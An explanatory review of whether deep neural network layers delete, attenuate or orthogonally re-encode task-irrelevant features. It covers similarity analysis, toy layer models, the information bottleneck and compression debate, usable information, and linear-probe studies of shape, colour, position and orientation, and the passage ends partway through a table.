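# Do deep layers of a neural network discard task-irrelevant information or keep it in orthogonal subspaces?

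## Why do later layers look less like the input?

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple calculations. The first layer receives the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph. Each later layer works on the numbers from the layer before it, and the last one gives the answer, such as the name of an object. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections (the weights) until the answers are mostly right. In a trained network, the internal activity becomes less like the input from layer to layer. Two photographs of dogs can differ in nearly every pixel and still produce almost the same activity near the output.

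Researchers explain this change in two broad ways. The first is that the network discards whatever its task does not need, so later layers gradually lose information about background, lighting and position. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) describes the ideal case, in which the network removes all irrelevant information and retains all relevant information. The second is that most of the detail survives in a part of the layer's activity where it does not interfere with the task. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) recommended a similar design goal of separating as many of the underlying factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical.

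### Representations, directions and subspaces

A layer's representation of an input is the list of activation values the layer produces for that input. If the layer has D units, this list is a point in a space with D axes, one per unit. Changing some property of the input moves the point. A direction in this space is a vector of length one that gives the proportions in which the units change together. The points reachable by combining a few directions form a subspace, which is a line for one direction and a plane for two. Two directions are orthogonal, or perpendicular, when their dot product is zero, so moving along one doesn't change the position along the other.

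Directions in a layer's activity need not line up with individual units. In a layer of two units, the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are perpendicular, yet each involves both units. A layer can therefore keep two kinds of information in separate directions while every unit responds to both. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found something similar in recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in at each time step. They removed parts of the activity and scored how selectively each removal damaged one of two tasks. In networks with a smooth, saturating activation function, the score was 0.00 for groups of units but 0.37 for subspaces found by rotating the axes.

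*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) uses s for the feature of interest and n for any other feature. Here, s is a relevant variable, meaning one that the trained task requires the network to report, and n is an irrelevant one. Relevance depends on the task, so colour is relevant when a network sorts fruit by ripeness but not when it sorts by shape.

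### Comparing a layer with the input

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, while a late layer may have a few hundred or a few thousand units, none of which corresponds to a particular pixel, so there is no way to subtract one from the other. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008), written for comparing brain recordings with computational models, proposed comparing the distances between stimuli in each representation instead. Every representation has such distances, whatever its units are.

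*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes how to compare two representations of the same stimuli. The researcher records the pattern of activity for each of N stimuli, then computes the distance between the patterns for every pair, either as the Euclidean distance or as one minus their correlation. These distances form a square table with zeros on the diagonal and N(N−1)/2 distinct entries off it. The researcher then makes a second table from the other representation and correlates the entries of the two. Nili and colleagues recommend a rank correlation because there is seldom reason to expect the two sets of distances to be proportional. To compare a layer with the input, the researcher makes one table from the pixels and the other from the layer.

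*Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks* examines the distances between simple drawn shapes in VGG-19, a 19-layer network trained to classify photographs. At the first layer, these distances correlated with the pixel distances at 0.966. The pattern stayed much the same until the very deep layers and then changed. In the last layer, pairs of irregular shapes that differed little in their pixels, one curved and one straight-edged, lay significantly further apart than pairs of regular shapes. When the same architecture had random weights, its distances correlated with the pixel distances at 0.999 in the first layer and continued to resemble them in later layers, so training is responsible for much of the change.

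The distances in late layers tend to follow categories instead. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* reports that the earlier layers of two networks agreed better with tables built from visual features, and the final layers with tables built from object categories. But layers can come to represent categories without losing everything else. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) used images in which shape and category varied independently, for example 54 objects from six categories and nine types of shape. It compared every layer of four networks with human judgements of both properties. Correlations with category judgements were at or below the threshold of significance until the last few layers, and reached 0.24 to 0.37 at the end. Correlations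 with shape judgements were still 0.32 to 0.36 in the final layers, roughly the same as in the first layer. This result is helpful, though shape is hardly irrelevant for a network that recognises objects. "Orthogonal" in the title also refers to the independence of shape and category, and the study did not measure angles between directions.

How sharply later layers appear to depart from the input depends on the measure. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) compared each layer of a 152-layer image network with the output. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used similarity score sensitive to large-scale structure, rose steadily from the early layers on, while the number of nearest neighbours each image kept changed less smoothly. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) found, in two networks that make predictions from data tables, that CKA between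 distant layers stayed fairly high even though the individual representation vectors turned far from their earlier directions.

### What may have become of the irrelevant detail

Suppose that a late layer's distance table no longer resembles the table of the input. Several things could have happened to n.

If a layer deletes n, inputs that differ only in n have identical representations there. Neither later layers nor an outside observer can then recover any information about n from that layer beyond what s provides.

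Under attenuation, n still changes the representation, but much less than s does. "Discarding" means either deletion or attenuation. The two are easy to confuse in practice, because a small measured effect of n could come from attenuation or from deletion plus measurement error.

Orthogonal coding means that s and n move the representation along perpendicular directions, so each can be read without the other. The effect of n can still be large. In entangled coding, the directions overlap, so a change in n disturbs the reading of s.

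Finally, the layer may re-encode n in a form that only a nonlinear decoder can read. Researchers usually look for a variable in a layer with a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained on the frozen network's activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the units, and some codes can't be read by any weighted sum. As Pohl and colleagues point out, a decoder's success gives only a lower bound on what the activity contains. A failed linear probe is therefore poor evidence that the layer has discarded n.

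More than one of these explanations can be true of the same network. Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, treat discarding and separation into non-interfering subspaces as different strategies that a representation can combine. Compared with an untrained baseline, the final layers of their trained networks were typically less responsive to background and lighting but more responsive to object pose and camera viewpoint. Two explanations can even hold for a single variable. Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues (2024), in *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making*, found that a distracting stimulus became harder to decode in later layers and was also represented in directions closer to perpendicular to the target's.

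Which explanation is right matters for reusing networks, protecting privacy and interpreting models. People often reuse a network's layers for tasks it was not trained on, and Bengio and colleagues observe that it is hard to know in advance which features those tasks will need. None of them can use a feature that has been deleted. For privacy, however, deletion is useful. If a phone sends late-layer activations to a server instead of a photograph, the photograph is protected only to the extent that the layers have lost its information. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, found that a layer's immediate input generally becomes harder to reconstruct with depth, which is encouraging but does not guarantee that the original image is unrecoverable. For people who inspect a model's internal activity, the risk is that a probe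 can read an orthogonally coded variable that has no influence on the model's answer and miss a nonlinearly coded one that does.

### Why falling similarity cannot decide

A small example shows that comparing distance tables in the usual way does not distinguish these cases. Let s and n each be +1 or −1, and let the input be (s, 3n). The irrelevant variable, n, dominates the input, as the background often dominates the pixels of a photograph. The four stimuli form six pairs, of which two differ only in n, two only in s, and two in both. The table gives the squared distance for each kind of pair at the input and at four possible late layers, followed by the Pearson correlation between each layer's six distances and those of the input.

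| | Input (s, 3n) | Layer (s, 0) | Layer (3s, n) | Layer (0, 3n) | Layer (s, s·n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that differ only in n | 36 | 0 | 4 | 36 | 4 |
| Pairs that differ only in s | 4 | 4 | 36 | 0 | 8 |
| Pairs that differ in both | 40 | 4 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Correlation with the input | 1 | −0.41 | −0.32 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Lost variable | none | n | none | s | none |

The layer (s, 0) has deleted n, and its similarity to the input is −0.41. The layer (3s, n) has lost nothing, since dividing its first number by three and multiplying its second by three restores the input exactly, but its similarity is almost as low, at −0.32. An experimenter who saw either figure could not tell whether the layer had deleted n or only rescaled the two numbers.

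The method does worse on the remaining columns. The layer (0, 3n) has deleted the one variable that the task needs, yet it looks almost exactly like the input. The layer (s, s·n) keeps both variables, since the product of its two numbers is n, yet no other layer looks less like the input. It also re-encodes n in a way that a linear probe cannot read, because the two stimuli with n = +1 sit at opposite corners of a square and the two with n = −1 at the other corners, so no straight line separates them. Using rank correlations does not fix the method. In the order of the table they are 0, 0.5, 0.87 and −0.87, so a layer that has lost nothing still has the lowest score.

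Distances depend mostly on whatever varies most. Rotating the space leaves every distance unchanged, so a move into perpendicular directions would not by itself lower the similarity. The similarity falls in the layer (3s, n) because s is amplified and n is reduced. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that several popular similarity measures are equivalent to asking how well linear decoders on two representations agree, averaged over many possible targets. That average doesn't establish whether a particular variable is still there. Similarity can instead be defined by content. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) counts two representations as similar when neither has any information about the input that the other lacks. By that standard, (3s, n) and (s, s·n) are both perfectly similar to the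 input, and (s, 0) is not.

### A layer with adjustable overlap

The linear cases all fit into one formula for a toy layer:

h = a·s·u + b·n·v + noise

Here h is the representation, and u and v are unit vectors separated by an angle θ. The numbers a and b set how strongly s and n move the representation. The noise is everything else that affects the layer, and we assume it is independent of s and n and equally large in every direction. Deletion of n means b = 0, and attenuation means b is nonzero but small compared with a. Orthogonal coding means θ = 90°, and the coding becomes more entangled as θ shrinks towards zero. The layer (3s, n) has a = 3, b = 1 and θ = 90°, so it codes the variables orthogonally and moderately attenuates n. The layer (s, s·n) does not fit this form because it would need another term for the product s·n.

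Without noise, a decoder could recover an attenuated signal by scaling it back up. With noise, the signal is lost in practice when b is small enough, even though n still has some effect.

The angle θ between u and v affects how much n interferes when the next layer reads s by projecting h onto u. Apart from noise, the projection gives a·s + b·n·cos θ, where the second term is the interference from n. With a = 1 and b = 3, the interference is about 0.5 at 80°, too small to change the sign of the result. At 60° it is 1.5, and the sign is wrong for the two stimuli in which s and n have opposite signs. Projecting instead onto the direction in the plane of u and v that is perpendicular to v cancels n and leaves a·s·sin θ, which is 87 per cent of the full signal at 60° but 17 per cent at 10°. So entangled variables can often be separated linearly, but the signal is weaker against the same noise.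 At θ = 0, both variables lie on the same line and no projection can cancel n. If a = 3 and b = 1, the four stimuli then lie at 4, 2, −2 and −4, so the sign gives s, but finding n takes a nonlinear rule. If a and b are equal, two of the stimuli fall on the same point and some of the information is lost.

The formula also shows that the problem lies less in the distance table than in reducing it to one correlation with the input. If we ignore the noise, the squared distance is 4a² for pairs that differ only in s and 4b² for pairs that differ only in n. For the two pairs that differ in both, it is 4a² + 4b² + 8ab·cos θ and 4a² + 4b² − 8ab·cos θ, which are equal only when the coding is orthogonal or one of the variables is absent. An experimenter who knows s and n for every stimulus can therefore work out a, b and, if neither is zero, the angle θ. This requires stimuli in which s and n vary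 independently, which natural data often lack. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a test set in which red apples tend to be ripe and green ones do not, so a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness.

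## What does it mean for a network to discard information?

The examples above have only four stimuli, so we can see by inspection which variable a layer has lost. Real networks require a measure, and many researchers first turned to mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information gives deletion an exact definition, but it also led to a long dispute, because in many ordinary networks its true value can't change during training.

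### Mutual information

The entropy of a variable, H(X), is the uncertainty about its value, measured in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among 4,096 equally likely inputs has 12 bits, because 2¹² = 4,096. H(X|T) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows T. The mutual information between X and T is the difference:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

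Suppose s and n in the earlier table are independent coin flips, so the input contains 2 bits. The layer (s, 0) has 1 bit of information about the input and none about n. The layers (3s, n) and (s, s·n) both have the full 2 bits, because an invertible function leaves mutual information unchanged. Rescaling a layer, which made the distance tables misleading, therefore doesn't affect mutual information. Mutual information also measures partial loss. When s and n move the layer equally far along the same line, two of the four stimuli produce the same activations, and 1.5 bits remain.

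If each layer computes its activations only from the layer before it, a rule called the data processing inequality applies:

I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ I(X;T₃) ≥ …

The same holds with n in place of X, which is why later layers can't recover a variable that one layer has deleted.

### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck is a formal description of an ideal summary. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1999 paper and, in a different context, to work by Witsenhausen and Wyner in 1975. Given an input X and a label Y, the summary T should contain as little information about X as possible while still predicting Y. The best T minimises

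I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y)

where a larger β puts more weight on the label. In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed applying this to neural networks. They suggested plotting each layer as a point with I(X;T) on one axis and I(T;Y) on the other, and expected well-trained layers to approach the best possible trade-off.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, followed these points through training. Their networks had up to seven layers, the narrowest with two units, and gave a yes-or-no answer for each of 4,096 input patterns. The activation function was tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. To estimate the information, they sorted each unit's activation into 30 equal bins over this range and counted how often each combination of bins occurred.

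Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that training had two phases. In a short fitting phase, the layers gained information about the label. In a compression phase that took up most of training, the layers discarded information about the input. The researchers attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small samples of the data, and believed that compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting.

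### Why the true information stays fixed

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explains why a deterministic network can't have a literal compression phase. Once the weights are fixed, the same input always gives the same activations. Knowing the input X therefore leaves no uncertainty about the activations T, so for a finite set of inputs the mutual information I(X;T) equals H(T), the entropy of the activations.

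The tanh function always increases, so its output determines its input. Two different inputs to the network therefore produce different activations in every layer, except for a set of weights with zero probability. This is true even when a layer has fewer units than the one before. For example, a single unit with activation 0.5s + 0.001n, where s and n are each ±1, has four distinct possible values (0.501, 0.499, −0.499 and −0.501), so it encodes both bits. If no two inputs merge, the entropy of a layer's activations, H(T), equals the entropy of the input, H(X). For 4,096 equally likely patterns, that is 12 bits in every layer throughout training.

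With continuous inputs, the value is infinite, because an exact real number has infinitely many digits and the activations determine infinitely many of them. In both cases, the value is independent of what the network has learned. A later proof that language models almost never give two different prompts the same representation uses a similar argument.

The fall that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured must then come from the binning. Thirty bins between −1 and 1 are each about 0.067 wide, so 0.499 and 0.501 fall in the same bin and the estimate for the unit above is 1 bit. With bins 0.001 wide, the estimate is 2 bits. The binned estimate measures how widely the representations spread over the bins. As training draws inputs of the same class together, they occupy fewer bins and the estimate falls, although every input still has its own point. Goldfeld and colleagues confirmed that with small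 enough bins the curves rise to 12 bits and stay there. A falling binned estimate is therefore a sign of clustering. In this report's terms, it shows attenuation relative to bin width and is not evidence of deletion.

### Tests of the compression phase

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the original result, then switched the activation function to ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Estimated with 100 bins covering the full range of activity, information about the input rose throughout training in all the ReLU layers. Larger networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, showed the same contrast between activation functions with a different estimator of information.

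A model with a single hidden unit shows why tanh and ReLU differ. As the weight grows, a tanh unit's output moves close to −1 or 1 for more inputs, until nearly every input falls into one of the two end bins and only about 1 bit of information about the input is left. A ReLU unit has no upper limit, so its positive activations keep spreading into new bins.

Saxe and colleagues also tested whether randomness in the training updates causes compression, and whether compression helps networks generalise. Tanh networks compressed just as much when each update used the whole dataset, which removes the randomness. Some networks compressed and still overfitted, while others generalised well without compressing.

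Goldfeld and colleagues made the information finite by adding Gaussian noise to every hidden unit during both training and use, which made nearby representations hard to tell apart. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 did not make an MNIST network less accurate: it made about 50 validation errors with or without the noise. In the small tanh network, information first rose and then fell as the representations of each class gathered into clusters. When training kept the weights close to orthonormal, the clusters and the compression disappeared, and test accuracy was 98 per cent instead of 97. ReLU versions showed almost no compression, but a tiny network with leaky ReLU did compress. Leaky ReLU never saturates, so compression does not require saturation.

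All of these studies were about the total information in the input. Information about n matters more for this question, and two experiments used inputs with a known irrelevant part.

In *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018) generated inputs of 500 numbers from 100 hidden variables. The label was the sign of one variable, so the other 99 were irrelevant. They restricted the weights so that they could calculate mutual information with a formula from statistical physics, assuming a very small amount of noise. After a brief initial rise in some layers, information about the input fell in every hidden layer during training, with both ReLU and a bounded activation function. The fall was no steeper in deeper layers. A linear network trained on inputs without such structure gained information throughout training.

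Saxe and colleagues separately measured the information a linear network had about 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. Total information about the input rose, but information about the irrelevant inputs fell after an initial increase. It fell while the network was still learning the relevant inputs, so there was no separate compression phase. A plot of total information can therefore fail to show that a network is reducing its information about irrelevant inputs.

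This experiment supports discarding more directly than the original plots do. But information about n can fall either because the network attenuates n or because s has grown along an overlapping direction and masks n, and the information value alone doesn't show which happened.

### The replies

The theory's supporters had a partial answer from the start. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledged that mutual information ignores the complexity of a deterministic function, and proposed adding a little noise to fix this. On that view, binning is a reasonable way to ignore differences too fine to matter. The noisy networks give this defence some support, since their compression is real. Gabrié and colleagues also thought their own result supported the claim that compression can occur without a doubly saturating activation function. Shwartz-Ziv's 2022 dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep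 Neural Networks*, includes the 2017 study and a later manuscript on compression and generalisation.

Saxe and colleagues object that the networks contain neither bins nor noise. The analyst adds these and chooses their scale, so two networks that compute exactly the same function can receive different compression scores. The objection seems right for any claim about how much a network compresses, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that training brings the representations of same-class inputs closer together, an effect both sides observed.

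The information bottleneck is also questionable as an ideal when the input fully determines the label, as it does in most classification datasets. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, prove that the layers of an accurate classifier can then differ in how much they compress but not in how well they predict, so there is no strict trade-off between the two as depth increases. They also show that a trivial summary can be optimal, such as one that outputs the correct label with some fixed probability and zero otherwise.

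### What newer estimates find

Information is also harder to estimate in larger networks, because the number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, reduced the dimensions first. They added noise to a convolutional MNIST classifier, summarised each image and each layer by four numbers, and estimated the information between the summaries. They found no clear large-scale compression phase, though there may have been several smaller phases that varied from layer to layer.

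Their method can show a loss of information that happened in the summary and not in the network. They prove that a summary can have the lowest possible squared error and still lose any amount of information, because the directions with little variance may be the informative ones. For example, if s moves a layer by 1 and n moves it by 0.05 in a perpendicular direction, the best one-number summary by that measure keeps s and drops n, even though the layer still encodes both.

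Results for larger image networks also depend on the estimator. Spiridonov and colleagues cite an analysis of the 16-layer network VGG16 that found both fitting and compression. In that analysis, the estimated mutual information for one layer violated the data processing inequality, which true mutual information can't do when each layer is computed only from the one before it.

The cleanest recent test uses networks whose layers can hold only a finite amount of information. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained 375 networks with hidden units that output only 0 or 1. A layer of ten such units has at most 1,024 patterns, so it can hold no more than 10 bits. Estimates of this information can still be unreliable, because an estimate from N samples can't exceed log₂N bits. With 10,000 test images, only layers of up to about ten units give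 reliable values. Nothnagel and Geiger conclude that several earlier studies of binary or rounded networks used layers too wide for their data.

In most experiments within the reliable range, compression left the information at the end of training at least 25 per cent below its peak. One MNIST network with 96.8 per cent accuracy finished with slightly more than log₂10, or 3.3 bits, in its last hidden layer. This suggests the layer had mostly reduced the images to ten patterns, one for each digit, and deleted nearly everything else about the handwriting. The result is good evidence that training can make a network delete information, at least in a narrow layer with the coarsest possible activations. But compression did not reliably improve accuracy. Across architectures and datasets, the rank correlation between retained information and accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86.

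*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reformulates information bottleneck theory partly because the original compression term is constant or infinite in deterministic networks. According to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), plots that show finite values for this term generally depend on an extra choice, such as bins or injected noise. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) uses the spread of a layer's representations within each class to set an upper limit on the layer's superfluous information, which ties compression to the clustering that training produces in classifiers.

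### What can delete information

Real networks do contain operations that merge inputs, so the argument about tanh has limits.

A ReLU unit outputs zero for every negative input. If all the units that respond to n are at zero for some group of inputs, any two of those inputs that differ only in n produce the same output. Whether this happens depends on the weights. For example, a pair of units computing max(0, x) and max(0, −x) preserves x, because the difference between their outputs is x.

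Pooling replaces a patch of activations with one number. Max-pooling keeps the largest value and drops the others, along with the position of the largest, though other units may still carry the missing details. Goldfeld and colleagues studied an MNIST network with two max-pooling stages. Even when they reduced each activation to one of two values, nearly all of the 10,000 images remained distinct in every layer.

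A linear layer with fewer units than its input must ignore some directions, so it deletes any variable that changes the input only along those directions. In practice, the inputs may not vary along them. Spiridonov and colleagues counted how many principal components (the directions of greatest variance) made up 98 per cent of the variance in a layer's input, and divided that count by the number of output channels. When this ratio was below 1, a linear decoder could reconstruct the layer's input almost perfectly, however deep the layer was. The nominal reduction in width predicted reconstruction less well. Four layers of ResNet50 all nominally narrowed their input ninefold, but the share of variance recovered ranged from 0.38 to 0.85.

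Finally, computers store activations with finite precision. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 0.5 are a few hundred-millionths apart. The unit 0.5s + 0.001n therefore preserves n, but 0.5s + 0.000000001n rounds to 0.5 or −0.5, and n is lost. Rounding also makes saturation delete information, since the tanh of any number above about 9 is stored as exactly 1. Strong enough attenuation therefore becomes deletion, though at a scale far smaller than the bins that started the dispute.

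### Usable information

Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited ability to decode. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with encrypted messages. An intercepted message may have high mutual information with the sender's plans and still be useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. Their alternative begins by specifying a family of decoders, V. The usable information that a layer T has about n is

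I_V(T→n) = H_V(n) − H_V(n|T)

H_V(n|T) is the lowest average error that any decoder in V can achieve when predicting n from T, where error is the negative logarithm of the probability the decoder gives to the correct value. H_V(n) is the lowest average error without T. If V contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed Gaussian error, usable information equals the variance of n multiplied by R², the fraction of that variance that the regression predicts.

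Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing, so it doesn't obey the data processing inequality. Decrypting a message adds nothing to its mutual information with the plans but makes the plans far easier to predict. A later layer can likewise make n easier to read. The linear R² for n is 0 in the layer (s, s·n), but it rises to 1 if the next layer multiplies the two numbers. Usable information can also be estimated more reliably than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a suitably limited family of decoders, the estimation error shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of samples.

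The reconstruction score that Spiridonov and colleagues use is a measure of this kind. In simple cases where they could calculate the true information, the score's rank correlation with it was 0.97 with the best possible decoder and lower with restricted ones. The score also gives more weight to directions in which the input varies a lot, so it could be high for the whole input even if a faint feature were lost.

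### The toy layer with noise

The toy layer h = a·s·u + b·n·v + noise shows how much the answer depends on these choices. Let b be 0.05, let u and v be perpendicular, and let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction. Projecting h onto v then leaves only 0.05n plus noise. Since n is +1 or −1 with equal probability, its variance is 1, and the best linear decoder recovers

R² = b² / (b² + σ²)

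With σ = 0.1 this is 0.0025/0.0125, or 0.20. With σ = 0.01 it is 0.0025/0.0026, or 0.96. The last column of the table is for a decoder whose squared weights must sum to at most 1. Xu and colleagues use a similar restriction in one of their examples.

| Noise (σ) | Best linear R² for n | Best guess of n correct | Mutual information with n | R² with restricted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 69% | 0.16 bits | 0.09 |
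| 0.01 | 0.96 | over 99.99% | 1.00 bits | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 bit | 0.10 |

In all three rows n has the same small effect on the layer, and the coding is perfectly orthogonal. Someone who saw only the first row would probably say that the network has discarded most of n, while the second row alone would suggest that it has kept n almost intact. The restricted decoder makes n look nearly absent in every row, even without noise, because the signal needs amplifying about twentyfold, which the decoder can't do. If the next layer multiplies everything along v by 20, the same restricted decoder reaches 0.96 in the second row, although this adds no information about n.

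This example also illustrates the objection from Saxe and colleagues. If we multiply all the activations in the layer by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten, the network computes exactly the same function. But b is now 0.5, so if the analyst still assumes noise of 0.1, R² rises from 0.20 to 0.96.

One way to avoid this is to measure the noise instead of assuming it. In a deterministic network, the noise that obscures n comes mostly from other input features that affect the activations along the same direction, so it scales with the layer's activations. An ordinary linear regression tested on new inputs already accounts for this noise, and the rescaling doesn't change its R². A more flexible decoder might still do better, since it could estimate some of those other features and subtract their effect.

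## Can irrelevant features still be read from late layers?

Linear probes trained on late layers can usually still read irrelevant features with above-chance accuracy. Training makes those features easier to read in some experiments and harder in others, and the conclusion depends heavily on what the probe's score is compared with.

### Training and scoring a probe

To test whether a layer encodes n, the experimenter freezes the network, runs a set of images through it and records the layer's activations h for each one. If n has several possible values, such as seven colours, the probe has a weight vector w and a constant c for each value, and it turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

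p(n = k | h) = exp(w_k·h + c_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j·h + c_j)

Training adjusts only the probe's weights and constants to raise the probability of the correct values. The score is the share of new images for which the probe gives the correct value the highest probability. With seven equally common colours, guessing would score 14.3 per cent. If n is continuous, the probe is a linear regression and its score is R².

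Above-chance probe accuracy is weak evidence that training preserved a feature, because a network with random weights also passes on much of its input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe on a randomly initialized BERT, a language model, could still predict to some extent whether sentences from film reviews were positive. An untrained baseline controls for this by running the same probe on the same architecture with random weights. Only the difference between the trained and untrained networks' scores can be an effect of training.

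A high score can also come from the probe itself. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently flexible probe can recover anything computable from the input. Even a linear probe can fit accidental patterns when a layer has many units and there are few examples. Hewitt and Liang therefore proposed training the same probe on random labels as a control. The real score minus the control score is the probe's selectivity. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applied this control to networks that track whether a count is odd or even. With shuffled labels, average accuracy stayed between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent, while probes trained on the true labels scored at least 99.97 per cent.

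As with distance tables, s and n must also vary independently in the data. Zeman and colleagues point out that shape and category tend to go together in natural images, so a probe for shape could succeed on those images by using category information.

### Shape, texture and colour

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) ran an early test with independent features and an untrained baseline. Their first dataset combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with each object at a random position and angle. Each image in the second dataset showed a large letter (the shape) made up of small copies of another letter (the texture). They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-50, to classify images by one feature and ignore the rest, then trained linear probes for every feature.

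Probes could read much of the feature information even before the networks were trained. In the untrained AlexNet, a probe read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer. On the letter images, it read both shape and texture from that layer with more than 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 4.3 per cent by chance. Accuracy fell in the two fully connected layers that follow but stayed above chance in the second. In the untrained ResNet-50, accuracy on the letters was about 25 per cent just before the network averages its activations over image positions, and slightly lower just after.

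Training made the relevant feature easier to read wherever there was room for improvement, and probes then read it well from every layer tested. Irrelevant features became harder to read than in the untrained network, but probes still read them with above-chance accuracy. In AlexNet, irrelevant features were most readable in the last convolutional layer and less so in each fully connected layer.

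Accuracy falls over the same layers in an untrained AlexNet, so the fall with depth alone is not evidence that training discards anything. The gap between the trained and untrained networks is better evidence, but its size may differ in other networks. Hermann and Lampinen narrowed AlexNet's fully connected layers to 29 units for the coloured shapes and 95 for the letters, and they left the effect of width as an open question.

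Which features survived also depended on more than their relevance. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, AlexNet kept colour almost perfectly readable, but in two of the three layers shape became harder to read than in the untrained network. The networks generally favoured whichever feature was easier to read before training: colour over shape, and shape over texture.

Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether a nonlinear probe can read a feature that a linear probe misses. They trained small networks on strings of 32 binary digits. Half of each string carried an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract. The other half carried a difficult feature that depends on whether two digits are equal, and this feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time. When the easy feature matched the label only 80 per cent of the time, the networks still relied on it, and the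 difficult feature became hard to read. A probe with a hidden layer of 64 units did only slightly better than a linear one, so the networks had probably not just moved the feature into a simple nonlinear code. But a linear probe could read a single input digit with about 80 per cent accuracy, even from the half of the string that was useless for the task. The networks had kept some information about individual digits, but not the combination of digits that defines the difficult feature.

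### Position, size and pose

In the visual system of monkeys, some features that are irrelevant to an object's category become easier to read at later stages. Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016), in *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream*, studied the chain of brain areas that supports object recognition, which ends in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. The images showed 64 objects from eight categories at varied positions, sizes and poses, against randomly chosen photographs. Linearly readable information about position, size and pose increased along the chain and reached human levels in IT. An artificial network trained to categorise photographs showed the same pattern, and every property tested could be read best from its last hidden layer.

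This is consistent with Hermann and Lampinen, because Hong and colleagues compared later stages with earlier ones, whereas Hermann and Lampinen compared trained networks with untrained ones. The two studies also tested different features. No weighted sum of pixels gives the position of an object in a cluttered photograph, because the object first has to be separated from its background. Later stages can therefore make position easier to read, even though the data processing inequality means they can't add information about it. The colour of a single object on a plain background is already easy to read from the pixels, so later layers can only keep it that way or make it harder to read.

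A comparison closer to Hermann and Lampinen's comes from monkeys. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* reports that training monkeys on objects increased the information in IT about an object's position and size, whatever the object was, with an increase of 20.5 per cent for vertical position. Learning to recognise objects can therefore make other properties easier to read out, at least in a brain that also uses them for many other tasks.

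### Orientation in vision transformers

A probe can also read a feature that has almost no influence on the distances between representations. *IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues, 2026) showed this for orientation in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and mix information between all of them at every layer. The stimuli were gratings (striped patterns) in all 720 combinations of 36 orientations, four phases and five stripe widths. At nine depths in each network, the researchers averaged the activations over the image patches and made two measurements.

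The first was a similarity score, which correlates the distances between the gratings' representations with the differences between their orientations. It is high when gratings with similar orientations have representations that lie close together. The second was a linear probe. Because a grating looks the same after a turn of 180°, the probe predicted sin 2θ and cos 2θ instead of the orientation θ. Its R² on held-out gratings was above 0.95 in every model and at every depth, including layers where the similarity score had already fallen. The layer (3s, n) from the opening table is a simple example of this, since its distances depend mostly on s, but a linear probe can recover n perfectly.

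The similarity score varied greatly with the training objective:

| Model | Training objective | Similarity score for orientation |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 and DINOv3 | Self-distillation: matching the outputs of another copy of the network | Stays high until about 60% of the way through the network |
| DeiT III | Classifying labelled images | Rises, then falls |
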